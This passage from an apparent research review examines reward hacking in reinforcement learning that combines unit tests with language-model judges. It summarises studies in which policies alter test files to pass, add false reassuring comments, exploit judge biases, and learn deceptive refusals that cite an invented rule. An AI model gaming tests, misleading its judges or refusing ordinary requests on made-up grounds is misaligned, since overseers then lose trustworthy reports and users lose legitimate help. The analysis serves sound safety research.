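The formula treats R as fixed, which is correct only if the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues built monitors with random errors by flipping some of the correct labels, so the policy could find no pattern in the mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these artificial monitors suppressed hacking and preserved programming skill at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A real judge's errors are systematic, so the policy can shift towards the hacks the judge misses, and R falls below the value the trainer measured beforehand.

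Preventing hacks may matter beyond the task itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a large model which learned to hack its training tasks also misbehaved in other settings. Penalising the hacks limited this wider misbehaviour. The researchers had reliable knowledge of which answers were hacks, so their position was closer to that of the supervisor in the workplace model, who sees true value, than to that of a judge that has to infer it from the text.

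### A judge that learns from demonstrations

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the gate T × J with a judge that keeps learning alongside the policy during training. The judge is a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish the policy's answers from a set of demonstrations. The reward is the test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration.

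In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B repaired faulty programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. Training on unit tests alone produced correct code, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. Training with both the tests and the discriminator raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as with tests alone, and the edits were about as small as human ones. The discriminator without the tests kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Unlike the judge that rewards polish in the made-up example, the discriminator added a signal that was useful in itself.

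A second experiment used arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return its solution with an unchanged copy of the test file. The trainer ran the solution against the returned tests, so the model could pass by altering them. After training on the test result alone, more than 96% of answers were hacks, however strong the penalty for drift. With the discriminator, 1% were hacks, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, close to what the model achieved when it trained on tests it could not alter.

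The demonstrations, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, were themselves imperfect, and 10% of them contained hacks. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator reins in hacking once it becomes common, because hacked answers then look typical of the policy. In theory, the best possible discriminator gives an answer the score

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

where ρ is how often such answers occur among the demonstrations and π is how often the policy produces them. If the policy hacks 90% of the time, a hacked answer scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one scores 0.9. If the policy hacks 10% of the time, both score 0.5 and the discriminator no longer favours honesty. On this formula the pressure should fade at around 10%, the rate in the demonstrations. The policy went well below that, so the formula cannot be the whole explanation.

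Adding the two signals worked about as well as multiplying them in the repair task, but much worse in the puzzles. With the judge scores of 0.1 for a hacked answer and 0.9 for an honest failure, adding gives the hack a reward of 1.1 and the failure 0.9, so the policy gets more reward by hacking any puzzle it cannot solve. Multiplying gives them 0.1 and 0, which nearly removes that incentive.

These results differ greatly from those of Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, but the tasks also differ in ways that favour the discriminator. An altered test file is easy to recognise in an answer that should contain the original, and the discriminator had thousands of examples of the same task to learn from. Damani and colleagues report that the joint training can be unstable and that the discriminator needs to be given the right features of an answer. In an experiment on story writing,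 where a judge's preference replaced the tests, a discriminator given the full stories focused on their length, and the policy's answers swung between long and short. The discriminator worked better when given only summaries of plot, style and tone.

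## When answers fail the tests and a judge approves

An answer that fails the tests but gets a judge's approval may be right, like the median program that prints 2.0 instead of 2, or wrong, like the one that never sorts the list but has comments claiming that it does. Whether a trainer should follow the judge or the tests depends on how common each kind is. Researchers can measure this on a fixed set of answers, before a policy can learn what earns the judge's approval.

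### One reward model, two checkers

Tao and colleagues tested a reward model and rule-based checkers on 750 mathematics answers. At its loosest threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of right answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of right answers and no wrong ones, while the strictest accepted 10.1% and 0.3%. These rates are enough to estimate how often the reward model is right when it approves an answer that a checker rejects. The best checker misjudged 16.3% of the answers, or about 122, all of them right answers that it rejected. Since it rejected 31.6% of all right answers, about 386 of the 750 must have been right, or just over 51%.

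Suppose that, among the right answers and among the wrong ones, the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a disputed answer is right as a product of three ratios:

(right answers / wrong answers) × (share of right answers the checker rejects / share of wrong answers it rejects) × (share of right answers the judge accepts / share of wrong answers it accepts)

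- With the best checker, this is 386/364 × 0.316/1 × 0.917/0.464 = 0.66, so the answer is right about 40% of the time.
- With the strictest checker, it is 386/364 × 0.899/0.997 × 0.917/0.464 = 1.89, so the answer is right about 65% of the time.

Among the answers that the judge approves, the best checker would reject 112 right and 169 wrong ones, and the strictest would reject 318 right and 168 wrong. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the trainer should accept the checker's verdict in the first case and the judge's in the second, even though the judge is the same model and gives the same verdict in both.

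A rejection from the strictest checker carries almost no information, because that checker rejects nearly everything. Of the answers the reward model accepts at this threshold, 67.7% are right. That share drops only to 65% among the ones the strictest checker rejects, compared with 40% among the ones the best checker rejects.

The assumption of independent mistakes hardly affects these two results. The best checker rejects every wrong answer, so the disputed answers always include the 169 wrong answers that the reward model accepts. The reward model rejects only 8.3% of right answers. If the checker also rejected all of those, 35% of the disputed answers would be right. If it rejected none of them, 42% would be right. For the strictest checker, the same reasoning gives a range of 65% to 67%.

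A stricter judge can reverse the result. For each threshold Tao and colleagues tried, the table shows the share of disputed answers that are correct, again assuming independent mistakes.

| Reward model's threshold | Best checker rejects | Math-Verify library rejects | Strictest checker rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 57% | 65% |
| 3 | 46% | 62% | 71% |
| 5 | 51% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 | 54% | 70% | 77% |

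At a threshold of 7, the reward model is right slightly more often than not, even against the best checker. The language model trained to check answers would be right more often, about 72% of the time, because it accepted only 6.3% of wrong answers. But this estimate depends much more than the reward model's on the assumption that the model's errors are independent of the checker's. The language model rejected about half of the right answers, and if awkward formats confuse both it and the checker, it may rarely approve the right answers that the checker rejects. The published rates are compatible with it being right in anywhere from zero to 84% of these disagreements.

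The first of the three ratios depends on the policy. If the error rates stayed the same but only one answer in ten was right, the reward model at its loosest threshold would be right in 17% of its disputes with the strictest checker and 6% of those with the best one. For it to be right in most disputes, more than 36% of the policy's answers must be right when the checker is the strictest one, or more than 62% when it is the best. Groups where every answer fails often come from hard prompts, so a judge's approval is least reliable on many of the prompts where it is the only signal left.

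Tao and colleagues also chose problems whose answers are hard to check, so their checkers rejected more right answers than usual. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected only 10.4% of correct answers, while a language model accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. If half the answers were right and the mistakes were independent, the language model would be right only about 21% of the time when it accepted an answer that the checker rejected.

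### How often judges accept failing code

For code, the rates vary so much between studies that no single figure describes judges in general. The table lists some of them, all from judges that could not run the code.

| Judge | Code | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | CoderEval, Java | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | CoderEval, Python | 35% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 2.4% | 26.2% |
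| GPT-4o | MBPP | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | QuixBugs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Single functions from longer programs | 5.9% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | UOJ-Bench, faults that standard tests catch | 15.0% | no right code in the set |

The CoderEval figures come from Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They had eight language models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models, and compared the verdicts with test results. The judges saw the task description and the code, but no reference solution. GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight, yet it approved 46% of the Python functions that passed and 35% of those that failed, so by Bayes' rule its approval multiplies the odds that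 a function is correct by only 1.3. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, approved 82% of passing Java methods and 79% of failing ones.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, instead found that judges usually rejected correct code far more often than they accepted buggy code. The study tested five judges on more than 700 short programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with one correct and one buggy solution. On QuixBugs, some of the judges did not show this tendency to over-reject.

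The type of bug may explain much of the difference. Many of the buggy solutions in the second study were correct programs with a fault inserted, whereas most of the failing functions in the first were a model's own unsuccessful attempts. Crupi and colleagues also took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted and broke each with a small change. Each judge then rejected at least 88% of the broken versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless changes, such as renaming a variable, so its success with inserted faults may partly reflect a tendency to reject unusual code. The first study's higher false-accept rates are more relevant to training, where a policy produces its own failed attempts, although that study's judges are older.

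More recent judges have also been cautious. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) split programs into functions, generated tests for each, and compared the results with verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini. The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. About half of the functions failed, so the judge approved a failing function in roughly 3% of all cases and rejected a passing one in roughly 24%.

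*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder material, the faulty contest programs of UOJ-Bench. Standard tests catch the faults in 479 of these programs. The other 1,046 passed those tests, but users of the contest site later found inputs that broke them. Without tools, nine models wrongly accepted 8% to 28% of the first set and 10% to 31% of the second. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15% and 24%.

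The second set contains the programs that the tests got wrong, so a higher rate there means that the judge and the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Eight of the nine models had a higher rate on the second set. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 9 percentage points, and below one point for three of the others. These results suggest that the errors overlap, but only slightly for most judges.

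Trainers can make a judge accept fewer incorrect programs, but it then rejects more correct ones. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it accepted almost no buggy code, but it rejected 73.2% of correct HumanEval solutions, up from 26.2% with a plain yes-or-no question. Deng and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a judge with an extra penalty for approving faulty programs. Calculated from the precision and recall they report on hard contest problems, the judge's false accepts fell from about 11% to 7%, while its false rejects rose from 23% to 37%.

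### Why judges approve of code that fails

Crupi and colleagues read a sample of failing functions that the judges had accepted, 15 for each judge. In 37% of cases, the judge had missed a bug, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly asked for. In another 32%, a correct solution needed objects or functions from elsewhere in the project that the judge had not seen. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, and the judge had accepted a function that followed one reasonable reading while the tests checked for a different one.

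Giving judges more context may not help much on its own. When Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python tasks that need no outside code, the judges were no more reliable. If a task description is ambiguous, a judge that approves a failing answer has arguably made no mistake. Whether to follow the tests or the judge then depends on what the trainer meant to ask for.

Authorship also seems to affect the judge's ratings, but the evidence is limited. In the Java tests, GPT-4-turbo overrated every model's code, by 19 to 41 percentage points on average, and underrated human code by 47 points. However, the human functions were the benchmark's reference solutions and all passed the tests, so the judge could err only by rejecting them. In a fairer comparison, limited to passing functions, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written ones and 28% of all Java functions.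 Crupi and colleagues suggest that it rejected more human code because such code looks less natural to a language model. The models may also have passed mainly on easier tasks, which would make their correct code easier to approve. The set contains no failing human code, so it can't be used to test whether a judge accepts more wrong code when a model wrote it.

GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java code more than any other model's, but the difference was negligible. The other judges showed no such preference. On this evidence, a trainer gains little protection against false accepts by choosing a judge from a different model family.

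The wording of a prompt can change a judge's verdict even when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two pieces of code and added one cue at a time to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or irrelevant text. Several cues pushed the judges towards a particular option, which raised accuracy when that option was correct and lowered it sharply when it was wrong. A distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

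The experimenters put these cues in the judge's instructions, which a policy cannot edit. The closest equivalent a policy controls is its code comments, which the judge also reads. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Moon and colleagues in which redundant code swayed judges without changing the program's behaviour. A false comment about sorting could plausibly sway a judge too, but neither result measures how often it would.

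### When the tests are wrong

Even published benchmarks can contain faulty tests. Before using CoderEval, Crupi and colleagues ran each reference solution on its own tests, and 59 of the 460 failed. A judge that approved those solutions would have been right, but a comparison with the test results would have counted each approval as a false accept. The researchers removed these problems and 27 others whose tests accepted an empty or dummy function.

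The problem is far worse when models write the tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 3 to 72 billion parameters wrote test suites that caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Suites from Llama models accepted 8% to 10% of correct solutions. The same models were much better at judging whether a solution was correct than at writing tests that accept correct solutions.

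The errors were concentrated in test suites that rejected the reference solution. When a suite accepted it, the suite rejected at most about 5% of other correct solutions. Trainers can therefore screen suites easily by running a solution they already trust.

This screening can change whether the judge or the test suite is more likely to be right when the judge approves an answer that failed the tests. In a made-up example, half of the answers are right, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the suite catches 97% of wrong answers, and the mistakes are again independent. If the suite rejects 58% of right answers, like the best unscreened suite, the judge is right in 84% of these disputes. If screening cuts that rejection rate to 5%, the judge is right in only 32%.

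Nechnech and colleagues applied such a screen, keeping only generated tests that the reference solution passed. To check whether these tests found real faults, they took programs that failed overall and replaced each function that had failed its own tests with the reference version. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of functions at random and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed. A judge that approved the failing functions in these programs would usually have been wrong.

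Some of their test results still conflict. Among the training examples for the model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1,397 programs passed the original tests even though at least one function failed the generated ones. Either the function mishandles an unusual input that the original tests leave out, or the generated test checks for something the task doesn't require. Nechnech and colleagues did slightly better when they kept the generated tests' results in these cases than when they ignored them, which suggests that many of the failures were real.

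### Letting the judge run the code

Running code helps most with the opposite error, the rejection of correct code. Jin and Chen had each judge propose a fix whenever it rejected a program. They then ran the original and fixed versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if the fix was unnecessary or made the program worse. The five judges' average false-reject rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false accepts rose slightly in most cases. Part of this gain was to be expected, because a benchmark's correct solutions should pass its own tests. The procedure starts only when a judge rejects a program, so it cannot catch a wrong program that the judge has approved.

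Deng and colleagues gave judges a sandbox where they could write and run their own tests, without access to the official ones. The next table shows the effect on two models and the result for Arbiter, a version of Qwen3.6-35B that the researchers trained for this work. The last column comes from a separate set of recent contest programs, one third of which are correct.

| Judge | Faulty code accepted, standard tests catch it | Faulty code accepted, standard tests miss it | Accuracy on hard mixed set |
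|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 13.2% | 12.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, sandbox | 28.2% | 32.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no tools | 26.5% | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sandbox | 34.5% | 36.8% | 77.6% |
| Arbiter, sandbox | 12.4% | 16.6% | 84.5% |

With the sandbox, both untrained models became much better at finding inputs that broke faulty programs, but they also accepted more of these programs. This is probably because a faulty program often passes the judge's own tests, and the judge then treats this as evidence that the program is correct. Without tools, Qwen accepted few faulty programs, but its accuracy was slightly below the 66.7% it would have achieved by rejecting every program in the mixed set, so it probably rejected most of the correct programs too.

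Arbiter avoided most of this after training with a reward that depended mainly on evidence. When a program was faulty, Arbiter earned only 0.05 for saying so and 0.75 for finding an input that made the program fail. An earlier version, rewarded only for its verdict, almost stopped running tests, because 85% of the training programs were faulty and guessing "wrong" usually earned the reward. But Arbiter could still earn full reward for approving a correct program without evidence, because no number of passed tests can prove a program correct.

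The judges in these experiments did not see the log of the official tests. When an answer fails, a log that includes the input, the expected output and the program's output could help the judge decide whether the test is sound. For the list 3 1 2, the log of the first median program would show 2.0 where the test expects 2, which is only a difference of format. The program that doesn't sort would print 1, which is wrong regardless of any comment. A log that reports only "failed" would not help the judge tell the two programs apart, and a judge that just repeated that result would add no information to the tests.

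Some disputes call for a better checker rather than a better judge. In Deng and colleagues' contest set, 6 of the 39 problems have more than one valid output, so comparing a program's output with a single reference could reject correct programs. The researchers wrote a separate checker for each of the six, which removes that source of false rejections without using a judge.

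## How training against a judge changes its errors

A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. During training, the answers shift at every step towards whatever the judge scores highly.

The harm depends on the kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to cause lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular prompts, which the policy cannot cause, gradually reduce accuracy or have only a limited effect.

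### The same reward model, stable and then exploited

Tao and colleagues trained policies on the scores of their mathematics reward model alone and repeated this on four sets of problems. They tracked accuracy on MATH500, whose answers a program can check.

| Training problems | Reward model's average score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, easy to check | Rose moderately | 0.75 to 0.78 |
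| OpenMath, easy to check | Rose gradually | About 0.8 by step 120, then stable |
| OpenMath, hard to check | From below 5 to over 30 by step 100 and over 40 by step 150 | 0.75 at step 50, below 0.2 at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| OpenMath, both kinds | Past 35 | About 0.8 at step 100, near zero at step 150 |

The reward rose fastest on the hard-to-check set, where accuracy collapsed. Tao and colleagues point out that the reward model had been trained on problems with easily checked answers, so the hard-to-check problems were unlike its training data.

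The way they built the sets suggests another cause. They generated solutions to 40,000 problems, then drew the easy set from problems whose solution passed a checker and the hard set from those whose solution failed. The hard set therefore contains awkward answer formats, but probably also problems that the generating model got wrong. A reward model that usually ranks correct answers first pushes the policy towards correctness when a group of rollouts includes correct answers, but if every answer in the group is wrong, its scores can only reward something else.

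Easy problems in the mixed set delayed the collapse by about 50 steps but did not prevent it. Whatever the policy learned on the hard problems also ruined its answers on MATH500. The stable runs are weaker evidence than they look, because 150 steps is short and a policy may find an exploit later.

The paper's main results show no collapse in accuracy. They report 79.6% on MATH500 with the reward model alone, for both the hard and the mixed problems, so they probably come from a checkpoint saved before accuracy fell.

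Making a judge more accurate can also make it easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested a small model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. This verifier did well on a fixed set of answers, but when it supplied the reward during training, its scores diverged from those of GPT-4o, which regraded responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Accuracy dropped, and training eventually collapsed. Training stayed stable with a rule-based verifier and with a model verifier that had not been fine-tuned.

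### Answers that deceive more than one judge

A judge that reasons before giving its score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned first and some of which scored directly. They then trained policies on general requests, with the small judges' scores as the reward, and used the gold-standard judge to grade the policies on 1,000 separate prompts.

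The next table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers measured it on ordinary answers, before any policy was trained against the judge. "Distilled" judges were trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Policy's gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
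| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers did not predict how well the policy trained against it would score. The judge with the lowest agreement in the table produced one of the best-scoring policies. When a policy was trained against the judge with the highest agreement, the judge's reward stayed high while the gold-standard score fell. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

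But the policies whose scores kept rising had not become more helpful. Their scores climbed sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule as the reason, and added text approving of its own refusal. All 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and the gold-standard judge still gave these answers high scores after several rounds of stricter instructions.

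The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but another policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, used a similar trick to reach 86.2% on them. Policies trained from the other two base models scored lower on this benchmark.

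Distillation may explain part of this. A small judge that copies the gold-standard judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so the same answers would exploit both. That would fit the results for the undistilled reasoning judges, where policies learned to exploit only the judge they trained on. It doesn't explain the success against GPT-4.1 unless the two large judges share weaknesses, which is plausible since both come from OpenAI. A second judge added to detect exploitation may therefore give high scores to the answers it should catch.

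### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

A policy can raise its score by getting the judge to misapply the criteria, or by meeting criteria that leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the weak training judge and gpt-oss-120b the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria but did not affect the reward.

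Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both. Accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore enough to tell which judge was better, unlike in the reasoning experiment, where the judges were closely matched. But it did not predict that the weak judge's new credits would become less reliable as training went on. The medical figure rose by about the same amount with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

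The loss also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

In 53,447 cases where the judges wrongly gave credit, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements (36%), counted something the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a loosely related point (29%). These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Training here led to more of the same kinds of mistakes the judge already made, whereas the policies trained on reasoning judges learned to give a kind of answer that ordinary test sets would hardly contain.

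The strong judge did not solve the problem with the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. A more accurate judge would apply the same incomplete rubrics more faithfully. Where a test of factual correctness exists, it could cover part of what the rubrics miss.

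Each configuration had only one training run, and the models on the panel may share the training judge's weaknesses. A gap between two judges' scores can also mean only that one judge is more lenient. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore treats a constant gap as a sign of fixed bias and a growing gap as a sign of exploitation. That check would have missed the deceptive refusals, because both judges' scores rose together.

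Mahmoud and colleagues offer a sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then compared the average log-probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the panel's score rose, with absolute correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

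In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases of known size to find out why policies exploit some biases quickly and others late or never. One judge graded the answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 to the score whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The unaltered rubric score showed whether quality was still improving.

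Qwen3-4B, trained on two sets of prompts with four biases each, exploited six of the eight biases. The table compares the step at which exploitation began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Prompts | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | Step 478 |
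| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | Step 116 |

The bonus was the same size every time, so auditing the judge alone would have made these biases look equally serious. The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers, because training reinforced the feature along with the good work before the bonus alone had much effect. There were only six runs, but the order held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.

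Exploitation spread fast once it began, except with the fixed format, which the model produced in only 66% of attempts even when told to use it. Exploitation also reduced the model's ability to follow instructions. The policy scored 33.3 on IFBench after training on instruction following without a planted bias, but only 23.7 to 27.3 after training with one, which was below its starting score of 31.7.

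A policy cannot learn from an exploit it never produces, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) builds its experiments around this. The expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

answers per step × share that contain the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

If 4% of answers contain the exploit and the judge accepts 10% of those, a step of about 250 answers yields one rewarded exploit on average, or 300 over a run of 300 steps. The researchers chose this level because a policy had exploited a deliberately weakened judge at roughly that scale. The risk from a judge's errors on some kind of answer therefore depends on how often the policy writes such answers as well as on the error rate, so even a low error rate can be unsafe if the policy writes them often.

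A similar result arose by accident in one of the 16 training runs that Su (2026) describes in the blog post *When the Judge Gets Played*, which covers four models and four mixtures of rewards. Qwen3-4B trained only on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer. Around step 400, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on SimpleQA, a test outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

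A fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training gave a lower figure, 31.3%, and the post doesn't reconcile the two. Only 6.7% of responses in that sample contained the reference answer, and 85% of those GPT-4o accepted did not, even though GPT-4o had been given that answer. The policy had learned a heavily structured layout. When Su had a model add such structure to the other policies' answers without changing their content, GPT-4o accepted 7 to 17 percentage points more of them. GPT-4o's bias toward this layout therefore applied to all 16 policies' answers, but only one policy learned to exploit it.

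### Does a test stop the policy from exploiting the judge?

Two of Su's mixtures combined the general-knowledge questions with mathematics problems that a program checked, and neither led to exploitation of the judge. But three of the four models trained on the general-knowledge questions alone did not exploit the judge either, and no answer was scored by both the program and the judge. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of applying a test and a judge to the same answer.

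Under a gate, the deceptive refusals would get zero reward on a coding task, because a refusal contains no program that could pass. A policy can still exploit the judge with answers that pass. Suppose all eight median programs pass, and two of them include reassuring comments that raise the judge's score from 0.6 to 0.8. With the reward T × J, GRPO gives those two programs an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, the same as if the two had passed and the six had failed. Programs must still pass the tests to get any reward, but the tests do not check whether the comments are true.

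*ReCode* (2025) has the closest evidence on what a gate does. It trained a policy to write code and used a reward model to score the reasoning behind each program. With a gate that counted the reasoning score only if the program passed, the score rose gradually and stayed moderate while coding performance improved. Under looser rules that could also count the score for failing programs, coding performance suffered.

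The gate prevented the worst outcome, in which the policy collects reasoning scores for code that doesn't work. Exploitation may still have occurred among passing programs. A moderate rise in reasoning scores could come from better reasoning, from reasoning that merely scores well with the reward model, or from both, and only an independent assessment of the passing programs' reasoning could show which.

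The main results of Tao and colleagues do not establish whether stratified scaling prevents collapse. After training on hard-to-check problems, their combined method scored 80.0% on MATH500, and training on the reward model alone scored 79.6% even though it later collapsed. The combined method's accuracy at the same late steps would show whether the tests prevented a collapse. The tests give no protection in groups where every answer fails, and such groups are most common on the kind of problem where the collapse occurred.

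In the programming experiments by Wong and colleagues, exploitation continued among passing answers. Most runs with a judge's penalty still ended with programs that replaced their own tests, passed, and escaped the judge often enough to make this worthwhile. The tests were deliberately defective, so the result shows what happens when a policy can defeat both the tests and the judge, but not when the tests are sound.

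Tests could even speed up the discovery of some judge biases. If programs that pass tend to have more comments than programs that fail, rewarding passes makes comments more common, which gives a judge that favours comments more of them to reward. The planted biases followed this pattern, but with a rubric score in place of the tests. None of these studies tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and an independent assessment among passing answers alone, which would be needed to address the question directly.

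### When the tests and the judge begin to fail together

Combining two measures helps less as the covariance of their errors grows, and training can raise that covariance from zero. In a made-up example, a policy produces 1,000 wrong programs. The tests accept 100 of them and a judge accepts 200. If the errors are independent, 20 programs pass both.

A gate with a yes-or-no judge rewards only those 20 wrong programs, while the judge alone would reward 200. The policy's mistakes are then rewarded a tenth as often, which should delay its discovery of an exploit. But the 20 might share a feature that the policy can learn, such as printing memorised outputs under a comment that describes a real algorithm. If training raises their share of the wrong programs from 2% to 30% and leaves the other wrong programs in their old proportions, the correlation between the two scorers' false accepts rises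 from 0 to 0.62, even though neither the tests nor the judge has changed.

The judge can also create the correlation by relying on a log that shows a pass. Suppose that, of 100 wrong programs that pass, the judge would catch 80 without the log but only 40 with it. It would then be half as useful on the programs it was there to catch, though its accuracy over all programs might improve because the log helps it identify the ones that fail.

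None of these studies measures this effect, either on fixed answers or during training. The closest evidence is from Deng and colleagues, whose untrained judges accepted more faulty programs when they could run their own tests, probably because they treated a pass as proof that the program was correct. Under a gate, a trainer can avoid this risk and lose little by withholding the log from the judge, since the judge's score counts only for programs that have already passed.

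Adding more judges is a partial remedy. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trains policies on the combined scores of several judges, acknowledges that this reduces the biases specific to each judge but not the ones they share. It also discards the answers on which the judges disagree most, and warns that this could remove cases where a single judge has correctly spotted a danger. A program that checks answers fails for different reasons than a language model does, since persuasive comments don't affect it. Before training, its errors should therefore be less correlated with a judge's than a second judge's would be, though no experiment here compares the two.

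A researcher could measure the effect of the log without a training run by showing a judge the same faulty programs with and without a log of the tests they had passed, and comparing how many it accepts. The 1,046 contest programs in Deng and colleagues' set that passed the standard tests and later proved faulty would suit this well. Repeating the comparison on rollouts from successive checkpoints would show whether the policy learns to exploit the judge's reliance on the log.

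## Does the mix beat tests alone and judges alone?

Showing that tests and a judge work better together requires three training runs that differ only in the reward: tests alone, the judge alone, and both. A mix that beats tests alone may still be no better than the judge alone. Several studies have made this comparison in mathematics and programming. The mix usually scored a few points higher, though not always for the same reason, and in one study it sometimes did worse than either signal alone.

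### Three rewards for the same mathematics problems

Tao and colleagues trained two models on three sets of problems, using a rule-based checker, a reward model, or their own method, HERO. HERO ranks answers by the reward model's score, but only among answers that got the same result from the checker. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 48.2 and OctoThinker-8B scored 33.3.

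| Policy and training problems | Checker alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
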